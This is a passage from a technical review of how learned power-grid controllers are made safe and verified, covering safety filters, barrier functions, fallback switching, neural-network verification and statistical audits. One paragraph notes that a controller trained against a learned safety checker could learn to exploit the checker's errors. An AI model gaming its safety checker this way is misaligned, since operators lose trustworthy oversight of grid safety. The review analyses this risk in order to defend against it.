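Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a score. The simplest way to include a limit is to subtract a penalty from the score:

score = benefit − λ × size of the breach

In the three-line example, each extra megawatt-hour of imports saves $30. If the penalty λ is $20 for each megawatt-hour above the N-1 limit, the controller scores better by breaking the limit. If λ is $100, breaking the limit lowers its score, at least in the situations that came up in training. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, warn that too large a penalty makes a controller overly cautious and discourages it from exploring. They add that penalised controllers can hover near a limit and occasionally cross it.

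Some training methods adjust λ automatically, an approach called Lagrangian relaxation. Su and colleagues report that it is the most common approach in power systems, but it can't guarantee that the limits hold either. Some versions restrict only the average breach over time, so they have the same weakness as NERC's yearly CPS1 score, in which good minutes offset bad ones.

A controller trained with penalties can still break safety limits, as an early experiment showed. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, simulated a small network with three generators and three controllable devices, such as batteries. The controller had to keep rotor angles within 0.1 radians of their normal values. When trained with a hand-tuned penalty, it broke this limit at first, then learned to stay within it, but broke it again in testing. Training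 had covered only some of the possible disturbances, and the score did not constrain how the network would respond to the others.

### Projecting commands onto the secure set

A projection filter works out which commands are safe in the grid's present condition. If the requested command is among them, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest safe command:

minimise (command sent − command requested)², subject to every limit

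The limits can be the same ones that SCOPF uses, although SCOPF looks for the cheapest dispatch instead of the closest.

Suppose imports are 940 MW, and the controller requests 80 MW and 40 MW of charging from two idle battery sites in the importing area. Imports would rise to 1,060 MW, 60 MW above the 1,000 MW limit. The filter cuts each request by 30 MW, so the sites charge at 50 MW and 10 MW. Taking all 60 MW from one site would also be safe, but the sum of the squared changes would be twice as large.

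A command can be safe now and still leave no safe command for the next step, for example because it drains a battery. Tabas and Zhang deal with this by calculating a robust controlled-invariant set, S. From any state in S, some command will keep the grid in S, whatever disturbance occurs within an assumed range D. The filter then permits only these commands:

safe commands = all u for which the next state is in S, for every disturbance in D

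S plays much the same role as the handover clause's F, the set of states from which the fallback controller can meet every limit.

Tabas and Zhang also avoid solving an optimisation problem at every step. Their neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each device, and a formula scales these numbers to fit the safe range. An output of 0 gives the command of a simple controller already known to be safe. If that controller would leave a battery idle, and the battery could safely do anything between discharging at 100 MW and charging at 60 MW, an output of −1 would mean discharging at 100 MW, and 0.5 would mean charging at 30 MW. No output can produce an unsafe command, and because the formula is in place during training, the network learns to use the safe range well.

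This controller stayed within the limit under the same disturbances in the test that the penalised controller failed. It also cost less to run than a linear controller with the same guarantee. The guarantee assumes a linear model whose errors, like the disturbances, stay within D. The paper leaves changes in network layout, such as the loss of a line, to future work.

### Simulating each action before taking it

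A shield works like TwinGridShield, trying out each command on a model of the grid. If the simulated grid breaks a limit, the shield blocks the command or sends a different one. This suits on-off actions such as opening a circuit breaker, for which there may be no meaningful "closest" safe command. (In the original version of shielding, according to Su and colleagues, engineers work out the forbidden actions before training starts.)

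*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines live simulation with a two-level controller. The upper level chooses an action, and the lower level simulates it one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its rating, the lower level rejects the action and does nothing. The stress test used a 14-bus network that had just lost a line, and each run lasted up to 200 steps.

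| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single-level, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the single-level controller last three times as long, but peak loading still averaged 114%, above the 98% threshold. One likely reason is that losing the line had already overloaded others. The shield can veto actions that would make an overload worse, but doing nothing instead doesn't remove the overload.

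These results are weak evidence for a balancing controller. The paper's appendix lists only two possible actions, disconnecting a line or doing nothing, so the controller did no balancing. Malik doesn't compare it with a controller that always does nothing, which would never need a veto and might have survived just as long. On a larger grid, the unshielded single-level controller completed all 200 steps, as the full system did, with a peak loading of 88% against the full system's 87%. The paper also contradicts itself about that grid, giving it 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, which is too few to connect them.

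The shield's test is also narrower than the N-1 criterion, because it checks only flows with all remaining equipment working. In the three-line example, the shield would approve the insecure transfer of 1,050 MW, which loads each line to only 88% of its continuous rating. A shield that enforced the N-1 criterion would face the problem Manoharan describes, which is that running the full calculation for every listed outage after every action is too slow.

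### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the grid may approach a limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the grid is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter then enforces the barrier condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition therefore allows h to fall quickly far from the limit, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the limit. If h starts positive and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

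For the three-line example, let h = 1,000 − T, where T is the import in megawatts. A simple step-by-step version of the condition lets h shrink by at most 20% per step:

h(next) ≥ 0.8 × h(now)

When T is 900 MW, h is 100. After the next step h must be at least 80, so T can be at most 920 MW. If the controller requests 960 MW, the filter cuts the request to 920 MW. If the controller repeats the request, the filter allows 936 MW on the second step, about 949 MW on the third, about 959 MW on the fourth, and the full 960 MW on the fifth.

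A plain cap at 1,000 MW would have allowed 960 MW immediately. Approaching the limit gradually helps because most equipment can't stop instantly and operators get more time to notice a problem. Designers choose the percentage. A very small one delays useful commands, and a very large one makes the barrier behave like a plain cap.

The rule works less well when the limit jumps. If a line trips while imports are 900 MW, the level they must eventually reach drops to 500 MW, and h goes from 100 to −400. The rule then requires the excess to shrink by at least 20% per step. At that minimum rate, imports would fall to 820 MW after one step, but they would still be 43 MW too high after ten and would never quite reach 500 MW. The specification must therefore keep its deadlines as separate requirements.

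### From one limit to a whole grid

In the worked step, the command sets imports directly. On a real grid, a command to a generator passes through its governor and turbine before it affects frequency. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) extends the method to handle this delay, using a model that includes both the generators and the power flows between them.

They call a grid's path safe if, at every moment:

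- |generator speed − normal speed| ≤ maximum deviation, for every generator
- minimum voltage ≤ voltage ≤ maximum voltage, at every bus

In the tests, frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz of normal and voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal. Each limit becomes a barrier function, h. For frequency, h is the square of the maximum deviation minus the square of the actual deviation, so a deviation of 0.3 Hz gives h = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

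The delay matters because a command may not immediately affect how fast h is changing, much as pressing a car's accelerator changes the car's speed first and its position only later. Engineers count how many times they must differentiate h before the command appears in the formula. In these tests, the count was three for frequency and four or five for voltage. The method builds a chain of that many barrier conditions so that the filter acts early enough.

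At each step the filter solves a small optimisation:

minimise (command sent − command requested)² + κ × slack²

subject to the barrier condition for each limit, relaxed by its slack, and the equipment's own limits on the command

The slack ensures that the calculation always has a solution. If it is zero, the barrier conditions hold in full. If no available command satisfies them all, the filter uses slack to allow some violation, which turns the hard constraint back into a penalty weighted by κ. Albustami and colleagues give an exact test for whether the available commands can satisfy one barrier condition, which could be used to warn operators. But several conditions can each pass the test and still conflict with one another.

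The offline part of the method uses reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state the grid could reach from a range of starting points under a class of disturbances. If that region stays within all the limits, no disturbance in the class can push the grid past a limit from any of those starting points. A simulation follows only one path at a time.

Suppose imports are somewhere between 890 and 910 MW. Each step, the controller may raise them by up to 10 MW, and demand may add up to 5 MW more. After five steps imports can't exceed 985 MW, so they are certain to have stayed within the 1,000 MW limit. After seven steps the bound is 1,015 MW, and the method can't certify the controller. The controller may still be safe, because it might not raise imports that far. When their filter might act, Albustami and colleagues make the similarly cautious assumption that it could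 send any command within its range.

They obtained two certificates, both for mild events. The first covers voltage on the Kundur two-area system, a standard test case with four generators, for 1.5 seconds while load rises by 2%. The second covers frequency on the 39-bus New England system for 2.5 seconds during a similar rise. It shows that frequency would stay at least 0.4 Hz inside its limits, and it took about eight minutes to compute. Both certificates assume that load stays within about 1% of its forecast path.

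The filter was less successful in harder simulations. When a generator tripped on the Kundur system, frequency still left the 0.5 Hz band because no command within the filter's range could have kept it inside. When load rose by 20% on the 39-bus system, the simulation collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter. With the filter, the grid survived, although voltage went outside its band. This result is valuable, but neither certificate covers the loss of a generator, which is a routine N-1 event.

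The theory also assumes smooth behaviour between sudden events, so it excludes equipment that hits a hard limit or does not respond to small errors, as with many governors. In the hardest case, the filter took 15 milliseconds per step on average but up to 87, exceeding the time limit of 20. When the researchers tried a 140-bus network, the preparatory calculation did not finish in a practical time. They tested the filter only with conventional controls, though it could be applied to a learned controller in the same way.

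### Switching to a fallback controller

A fallback design rejects a bad command, rather than repairing it, and lets a simpler controller act instead. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, Jin (2025) calls this a simplex architecture and describes it as one of the two typical ways to make reinforcement learning safe on a grid. The other is a safety layer placed on top of the learned controller.

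Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, applies the idea to secondary frequency control. The learned controller is a decision transformer, a neural network built like a language model. It learns from operating records, here simulated ones, to predict commands that lead to a good score. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds:

1. The network proposes new outputs for 48 generators.
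2. The first check predicts the flow on each line, using factors much like those in contingency analysis. It rejects the proposal if a flow would exceed the line's emergency rating.
3. The second check simulates frequency for one second, treating the whole grid as a single spinning machine. It rejects the proposal if frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz or change by more than 0.5 Hz per second.
4. If either check rejects the proposal, ordinary AGC issues the command for that step.

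The main test used a 140-bus model of the north-eastern grid with reduced inertia. Over 22 runs of 40 seconds, the checks rejected 0.78% of proposals, or about three steps per run. Shamseldein reports that the learned controller cut accumulated area control error by more than 99% compared with AGC. The test is weak evidence of how well the controller balances a grid, because AGC's error was already tiny and the simulator forced supply to match demand at every step, which kept frequency close to 60 Hz whichever controller was running.

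The contingency tests leave a larger gap, because only one line outage produced a usable result. Shamseldein tripped each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines in turn, and in 19 cases the power-flow calculation did not converge (it found no solution). Shamseldein attributes these failures to the test network, which is numerically difficult to solve after a line trips. But the calculation can also fail because the grid has no workable operating point left, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations. The calculation converged for all 20 generator trips, and the checks rejected about 1% of proposals during them.

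Other tests show that the result depends heavily on the particular trained network and the conditions. When Shamseldein tried a separately retrained version, the fallback took over 95–100% of the time. With the grid's original, higher inertia, the fallback took over from the main version 99.9% of the time. The fallback worked in these cases, but the learned controller contributed almost nothing. A sudden rise in rejections would be a useful alarm that conditions have moved away from those in training. A low rate is a less reliable signal, because the checks may be missing the problem.

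Shamseldein acknowledges that the two checks miss generators in one region swinging against those in another, because the second check models the grid as a single machine. The paper's damping ratio, a measure of how quickly such swings die out, was 0.0019 with the learned controller and 0.0051 with AGC. Shamseldein treats the difference as negligible in this simulator, but damping was still weaker with the learned controller, and neither check covers it.

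The design also sends AGC's command without checking it. This is reasonable only if AGC can recover from whatever state the learned controller has left the grid in. Because control can pass back and forth every tenth of a second, the design would break the handover clause in the worked specification, which keeps the fallback in control until an operator approves a return.

### What a filter cannot do

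The three 2026 filters check different limits.

| Limit | Malik | Albustami and colleagues | Shamseldein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line flows now | Yes | No | Yes, against emergency ratings |
| Line flows after the next contingency | No | No | No |
| Frequency | No | Yes, at each generator | Yes, for the grid as a whole |
| Voltage | No | Yes, at selected generators | Yes, but not gradual collapse |
| Swings between regions | No | Only if they breach a frequency or voltage limit | No |

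A filter does not protect against breaches of a limit that its model leaves out. None of these three enforces the N-1 criterion. On the three-line grid, a check against emergency ratings alone would permit imports of 1,500 MW while every line was in service. Engineers can fix this by calculating the N-1 limit for each network layout and including it in the filter, as in the barrier h = 1,000 − T.

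Even with a perfect model, a filter can approve an unsafe command if its measurements are wrong. Shamseldein leaves delayed and corrupted data to future work. The barrier filter may be especially sensitive to measurement errors because it needs estimates of every internal state of the generators and controls, and of how fast the disturbance is changing. Rates of change are hard to estimate from noisy readings. Like the fallback in the worked specification, a filter needs at least some measurements of its own.

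A filter also cannot find a safe command when none exists. Yuan, Zhao and Cortés (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove that their learned controllers keep frequency within its bounds, but they set no maximum on the power the controllers can use, and real batteries have one. Suppose the three lines are carrying 1,000 MW when one of them trips, and the batteries in the importing area are idle. With the 500 MW cap on the whole fleet, those batteries can supply 250 MW, which cuts imports to 750 MW. That meets the 800 MW limit that applies after 15 minutes, but not the 500 MW limit that applies after 30. Unless local power stations can provide the other 250 MW, someone has to disconnect customers. The filter could have prevented this only before the line tripped, by keeping imports low enough for the batteries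 and local power stations to bring them within the limits in time.

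## What evidence would show that a learned controller meets its specification?

A safety filter reduces how much anyone has to prove about the neural network behind it, but the filters researchers built in 2026 each leave out some limits, so operators would want evidence about the controller itself. This evidence is hard to get because the worked specification covers every permitted state and every listed contingency, which makes too many combinations to test individually.

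Engineers can draw on three kinds of evidence, which support different claims.

| Evidence | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of chosen scenarios | The controller kept the simulated grid within its limits in those scenarios | Every scenario that nobody ran |
| Formal verification of the neural network | The network's outputs stay within stated bounds for every input in a stated set | How the grid would respond, unless the proof includes a model of it |
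| Statistical certification during operation | With stated confidence, at most a stated share of the unchecked contingencies would breach a limit | Which contingencies those are, and how bad they would be |

All three rely on a model of the grid, so none of them would reveal an error in its line ratings.

### Simulating chosen scenarios

Simulation can include almost anything engineers can model, such as communication delays, governors and protection relays. It can also cover a whole contingency list. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) evaluates a controller by simulating the loss of each line on a list at every time step and checking for overloads. But these checks cover only the operating points that came up in the test.

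Good average results can hide rare failures. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that, in several studies of neural networks that propose dispatches, the networks' worst-case performance was often orders of magnitude worse than their average.

Testers can search deliberately for the cases in which a controller does worst. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained neural networks to choose which lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. (Conventional optimisation takes more than 15 hours to find the best choice on a 118-bus grid.) They then used an optimiser to search for the demand levels and fire risks at which a neural network's choices would disconnect the most load, even after operators had adjusted the generators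 as well as they could. This search always found more disconnected load than random sampling did. A search like this can prove that a controller is unsafe, but it may miss worse cases, so its result is only a lower bound and finding nothing doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

### Bounding a network's outputs

Formal verification covers a whole range of inputs at once. Take a tiny neural network that decides how many megawatts the battery fleet should use, while a separate rule decides whether to charge or discharge. Its input x is the frequency error, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and it has two neurons, A and B:

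A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, −x)

power requested = 500 × (A + B)

Suppose engineers want to prove that the request never exceeds the fleet's 500 MW cap. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Both A and B lie between 0 and 1, so the request is at most 500 × (1 + 1), or 1,000 MW. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the cap, because the method ignores the fact that A and B are never large at the same time.

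A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. For every x between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is on or below a straight line:

A ≤ (1 + x) / 2

B ≤ (1 − x) / 2

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves A + B ≤ 1, so the request is at most 500 MW for every frequency error in the range, including values that were not simulated.

Real networks have many more neurons, in several layers, and the straight lines fit less closely. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) describe a family of tools called CROWN, which carry the lines through every layer and adjust their slopes to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, the tools split the problem into cases, such as x above zero and x below zero, and bound each case separately. They stop when every case passes or when they find an actual input that breaks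 the limit. With unlimited computing time this always gives an answer, but a tool may run out of time and return "unknown".

Bounding the controller's outputs is enough to verify a cap on battery power, but most clauses in the specification concern how the grid responds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the same bounding and splitting to check stability and safety conditions for learned controllers.

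*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, 2025) gives two reasons why formal verification is impractical during training. It takes too much computation, and a designer has to write each safety property by hand, which may not be feasible for a complex task. A written grid specification would help with the second problem by supplying many of the properties. Giraud and colleagues partly avoid the computation problem by using only the fastest, loosest version of the bounds during training, which added about 42% to the training time on their largest grid.

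### The largest grids so far

The first formal guarantees for neural networks in power systems concerned security assessment, according to *Closing the Loop* (2022). *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) bounded the prediction errors of learned power-flow models on grids of up to 200 buses. The largest grid in the 2025 and 2026 work on AC operating limits appears to be the 793-bus network that Giraud and colleagues used.

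The neural network takes the demand at every bus and predicts the voltages of the cheapest dispatch. Formulas then give the power flows and generator outputs from those voltages. The verifier's task was to determine how badly the prediction could violate each limit if every load could be anywhere between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation was 0.05 times nominal voltage. The proven upper bound was 0.35, so the true worst case lies between these values. A violation of 0.35 would be severe, because the entire permitted band for continental Europe's 300 to 400 kilovolt network is only 0.15 wide. For a network trained in the usual way, without the bounds, the verifier could prove only that the violation was at most 53 times nominal voltage, which is too loose to be useful. "Verified" here means that the verifier computed a guaranteed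 upper bound on the violation, and that bound can be well above what an operator would accept. The best result was on a 57-bus grid, where the verifier proved that the predicted line flows never exceed their limits.

The proof also covers only the voltages that the network predicts. On the 793-bus grid, those voltages implied demand that differed from the real demand by about 15% at a typical bus, so the real grid would settle at a different operating point. Giraud and colleagues tried a second design that predicts only generator settings and uses an ordinary power-flow program to calculate the rest. This gets the physics right, but the verifier can't carry its bounds through a program that works by repeated approximation, so the line flows remain unverified.

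None of these proofs covers a contingency, because every grid was intact, and none covers the seconds after a disturbance. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) does address stability, using a learned function that resembles energy. It checks the function formally on small grids but only empirically on medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for formal checks rises steeply with grid size. Its claim that rigorous validity on the medium-sized grids "can be almost assured" is a reasonable extrapolation but not a proof.

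### Auditing a sample during operation

Audited Selective Verification, which Manoharan proposed in July 2026, needs no access to the neural network. It checks the operating points that a controller produces, whatever kind of controller it is. For each operating point, the method has four steps:

1. Score every listed line outage with the fast linear screen. The score is the worst overload that the screen predicts.
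2. Choose outages at random, without looking at their scores, and run the full AC power flow on each of them. This is the audit.
3. Take the group of outages with the lowest scores and use the audited ones to calculate how high the group's violation rate could plausibly be. If this figure is within a chosen budget, raise the score threshold to admit more outages and repeat. Stop at the first group that fails and keep the last threshold that passed.
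4. Run the full calculation on every outage above the threshold, and skip the outages below it that were not in the audit.

The guarantee is that, at a chosen confidence level, the share of below-threshold outages that would overload a line is within the budget. This requires a random audit and a correct AC model, but not an accurate screen. A poor screen produces a low threshold, so the operator has to run more full calculations. The guarantee also holds when a controller moves the grid into unfamiliar conditions, because each audit samples the present operating point.

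A simpler design calibrates the threshold once, on past data. Manoharan tested this with a budget of 15%. It worked on one grid, but on the other two the violation rate among skipped outages reached 50% to 86%. Updating the threshold as results came in did not solve the problem. When the screen rates dangerous outages as harmless, no threshold on its score can separate them from the safe ones. Adding a 10% safety margin to an ordinary screen made no useful difference either.

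With the audit, the violation rate among skipped outages stayed well within the budget on all three grids.

| Grid | Line outages per operating point | Outages that breach a limit | Breaches among skipped outages | Full calculations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 29% |
| 300-bus | About 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 1,354-bus | About 1,750 | 34% | 0.3% | 53% |

(For the largest grid, one of Manoharan's tables implies a saving of 77% instead of 53%, which contradicts the paper's overall range of 29% to 75%.)

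Manoharan also tested switching to a different controller on the 300-bus grid. The new controller minimised cost without N-1 constraints and raised the share of outages that breached a limit from 30% to 61%. A threshold calibrated on the old controller allowed a violation rate of 16.6%, slightly over budget. The audited method kept the rate to 4.3% but avoided only 16% of the full calculations. The new controller was a conventional optimiser, and Manoharan leaves tests of a learned controller to future work.

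### What a clean audit proves

Suppose that 5% of the outages below the threshold would breach a limit. The chance that one randomly chosen outage is safe is then 0.95, and the chance that 59 of them are all safe is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the controller violated its specification in 5% or more of outages, an audit of 59 outages would find at least one violation more than 95% of the time. An audit that finds none therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 5%.

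That still allows many unsafe outages. If 1,000 outages are below the threshold, a 5% rate means 50 violations. The 59 audited outages are safe, so all 50 violations could be among the 941 that nobody checked, a rate of 5.3%. Manoharan's main experiments used a 15% budget and 90% confidence, which would allow 150 violations among the same 1,000 outages.

The N-1 criterion allows no violations. To rule out a single violation among the 1,000 outages with 95% confidence, the audit would have to cover 950 of them, and checking all 1,000 would take little more work. The certificate also counts every violation equally, whether it overloads a line by 1 MW or starts a cascade. It covers only thermal limits, not voltage problems or instability.

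The confidence level applies to one operating point at a time. A controller that chooses a new operating point every five minutes chooses 288 a day, so at 95% confidence for each, about 14 of the day's certificates could be wrong. Manoharan's correction for repeated use divides the permitted chance of error among all the operating points. For 95% confidence in the whole day, each audit would then need 169 clean results instead of 59.

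For many grids it may be simpler to check everything. A full check of the 300-bus grid took about 3 seconds on one workstation, and the audited method reduced this to 0.8 seconds. An operator who dispatches every five minutes has time for the full check, and can split the calculations among several computers if the grid is larger. The faster method matters more for a controller that acts every few seconds.

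Audits may be more useful for events that nobody checks exhaustively. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs of line outages, and a random audit could put an upper bound on the share of pairs that are dangerous. Manoharan tested only single outages. If an audit starts to find violations among outages that the screen rates as safe, it could also warn operators that the controller has probably moved the grid into conditions where the screen no longer works. Manoharan suggests always running the full calculation on a few high-impact outages, which would remove the worst of the remaining risk if operators know which outages those are.

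### Neural networks that assess security

Operators could check far more contingencies if a neural network replaced the power-flow calculation, but early results were discouraging. In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) took models that had learned to predict flows on intact grids and tested them after a line outage. In most cases the error rose by a factor of 10 to 100. On a 14-bus grid, the best model's mean squared error rose from 0.051 to 1.467.

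Much of the problem was in the training data. The same model's error fell to 0.078 when about a tenth of the training cases included an outage. Later designs have done better. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) accounts for the network's layout and was tested with two lines out of service. On the 14-bus grid, its average voltage error rose from 0.00033 to 0.00072 of nominal voltage, and its errors stayed small on a grid of 6,470 buses.

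Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, avoid training on outages. They represent a lost line as extra power entering or leaving the intact grid at the line's two ends. The right amount depends on the voltages after the outage, so the method guesses the amount, uses the neural network to predict the voltages, corrects the guess and repeats. They proved that this process settles on an answer for all but 3 of 177 outages on a 118-bus grid, and in tests it did so for those 3 as well. But the proof does not show that the answer is correct, and accuracy fell noticeably for the outages to which the method was most sensitive. The method was also only modestly faster, taking 0.22 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, compared with 0.26 for the fastest conventional AC method on an ordinary processor.

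In August 2026 Georgia Tech announced a neural network that estimates a grid's security from live demand and generation data alone. Working with the utility Marietta Power, the researchers trained it on detailed simulations and combined it with a system that intercepts control commands. Commands that the network rates as potentially harmful go to a human operator or a second automated system for verification. An outside team will next try to break into the system, and a field demonstration with Marietta Power is planned.

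The model uses no data on the network's layout, including which lines are in service, so it can't fail as MISO's state estimator did in 2003. But demand and generation don't always reveal which lines are working. In the three-line example, imports of 900 MW are secure with all three lines in service. With one line out, each of the others carries 450 MW, which is above its continuous rating, even if demand and generation are the same. A model given only demand and generation would have to produce the same security assessment in both situations.

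The announcement reports "high accuracy" without a figure, and even an overall accuracy figure would not be enough. If 1% of operating points were insecure, a model that rated every point as secure would be 99% accurate. Operators would need to know how many insecure points a model misses.

### Who checks a learned checker?

A learned checker can be wrong in ways that its test results don't show. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power flow*, Parker (2026) trained a published type of model on 48,600 solved cases from a 14-bus grid, with about the same accuracy as in earlier work. Parker then used an optimiser to look for inputs where the model predicted a voltage of at least 0.94 times nominal, the lower limit, while the true voltage was 0.90 or less. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. One of the inputs it found differed from a training example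 only in a single generator's voltage setting, by 0.04.

If engineers trained a controller to cut costs and used a learned safety checker to penalise unsafe commands, the training would reward any low-cost command that the checker wrongly rated as safe. The controller could learn to exploit the checker's errors without anyone intending it, and a checker that performed well on ordinary data might perform much worse on that controller's commands.

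Harder tests would help, although even a large test set is a finite sample. *PFΔ* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) provides 859,800 solved power-flow cases on grids of up to 2,000 buses, including one- and two-element outages and conditions close to voltage collapse, where conventional solvers sometimes fail to find a solution.

A safer approach is to use the learned model only to save work. In Audited Selective Verification, a neural network could replace the linear screen without weakening the guarantee, because the audit still uses the full calculation. If the network were wrong too often, the operator would lose time, but the violation rate would stay within the budget.

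The software that verifies neural networks can have bugs too. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) describes the TorchLean framework, which uses the proof assistant Lean to check both a network's computations and the verifier's proofs, down to basic mathematical axioms. This removes most of the need to trust the verifier, but it can't confirm that the grid model is right.

### From the simulator to the live grid

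In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie reviews research on AI in power systems and finds that it still relies heavily on offline accuracy and a limited set of simulations. Xie argues that deployment also requires stress tests, closed-loop tests (in which the controller's commands affect what it measures next), fallback logic and human procedures that an auditor can follow. An operator could collect much of this evidence in stages, each closer to real operation than the one before.

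Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French system operator RTE, is a common starting point for testing controllers. In RL2Grid, a benchmark built on it, a controller typically acts every five minutes for a simulated month. According to Marzari and colleagues, the controller scores points for keeping the grid running, leaving spare capacity on lines and avoiding costly changes to the dispatch. A month-long run can expose a strategy that works at first but causes trouble a week later. However, the score does not include the N-1 criterion, so testers would have to check it separately. The five-minute steps are also too long to show frequency falling in the first few seconds after a generator trips.

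Physical test beds can show what happens in those seconds. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid with its own transmission lines and substations, and real-time simulators that connect to physical relays and controllers. These can reveal slow communications, a relay that trips unexpectedly or an inverter that doesn't follow its data sheet. In the laboratory's Aurora test in 2007, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breaker out of step with the grid. The commands were routine, but their timing caused the damage, and a model with five-minute steps could not have represented that timing. But a test bed is much smaller than a national grid, so it can't reproduce every interaction between distant regions.

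In shadow operation, the controller receives live data from the real grid, but its commands go only to a log. Engineers can see how it handles missing measurements, how often a safety filter would have rejected its commands and where it disagrees with the existing controller. They can't see how the grid would have responded to those commands. The log also becomes less realistic over time. If the shadow controller commands the batteries to discharge at 100 MW for an hour while the real fleet stays idle, the real fleet ends up with about 111 MWh more than it would have had. The shadow controller's next command is based on a charge level that its earlier commands would not have produced, unless engineers simulate the batteries separately.

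Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose a grid loses a large generator 20 times a year, and the shadow controller proposes a good response every time. By the same arithmetic as for the audits, a year of good responses shows with 95% confidence only that the controller would respond badly to less than 14% of such losses. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 events with no bad responses, or about 15 years. These figures also assume that the events are typical of future ones, that the controller is not changed, and that it behaves in a trial as it would in service. Engineers can add cases by replaying old disturbances in a simulator, but the value of these cases depends on how accurate the simulator is.

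Staged authority means giving the controller real control over a small amount of power and gradually increasing that amount. If the battery fleet's cap started at 10 MW instead of 500 MW, the worst swing would be 20 MW, and frequency on the grid in the worked specification would fall at only 0.005 Hz per second. Operators could compare the batteries' real response with the model's prediction at very little risk.

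At 10 MW, the controller hardly changes the frequency it measures, so the trial barely tests the feedback between the two. At 500 MW, its actions move the frequency, and a delay that was harmless at 10 MW could make it overcorrect repeatedly. Each increase in authority therefore needs new simulations at the higher level, and the operator should decide in advance which results would lead it to lower the cap again. The controller should also return to shadow operation after retraining, because a retrained network can behave very differently from its predecessor, as Shamseldein's did.

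## Do contingency lists cover software that fails the same way in many places?

Starting a controller at low power limits the damage it can do only if it runs in one place. If an operator approves the same software at 50 battery sites of 10 MW each, one hidden fault can move all 500 MW. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many devices fail at once from one cause.

Contingency lists cover software that fails the same way in many places poorly, because planners mostly assume that equipment fails one element at a time. The closest entry in NERC's planning table is the shutdown of several nuclear plants with similar designs, but it is classed as an extreme event, which planners need not guard against. European operators can list several losses from a common cause, but only if they recognise the cause beforehand.

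Suppose each of the 50 sites responds wrongly to 1% of disturbances. If the sites fail independently, they will practically never all fail together. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a single number, β, the fraction of failures that affect every device at once:

chance that all fail together ≈ β × chance that one fails

If β is 10%, all 50 sites fail together in 0.1% of disturbances, or about once in 50 years on a grid with 20 large disturbances a year. The average loss is 5 MW per disturbance with or without the shared fault, so the average would not reveal the fault.

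Four real disturbances show how far the one-at-a-time assumption can be from the truth. AI caused none of them.

| Disturbance | Trigger | Power lost | Loss used to size reserves | Device behaviour that enlarged the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California, 16 August 2016 | Wildfire under a 500 kV line | About 1,200 MW of solar generation | 2,850 MW for the western grid, in the current standard | Inverters misread frequency or stopped at low voltage |
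| Great Britain, 9 August 2019 | Lightning on a 400 kV line | About 1,900 MW of generation | About 1,000 MW | A wind farm's controls became unstable and small generators tripped |
| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | Rising voltage | About 2,000 MW of generation, then almost all supply | 3,000 MW for continental Europe | Plants did little to hold voltage down, then tripped when it rose |
| Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026 | Broken conductor on a 230 kV line | About 3,800 MW of load | 3,209 MW of generation for the eastern grid | Data centres switched to backup power |

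### Solar inverters in California

The Blue Cut fire burned beneath several high-voltage lines and caused repeated short circuits. Protection systems cleared the most damaging one in less than a twentieth of a second. NERC's 2017 report on the event found that the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar generation, although the plants were still connected and the grid was live.

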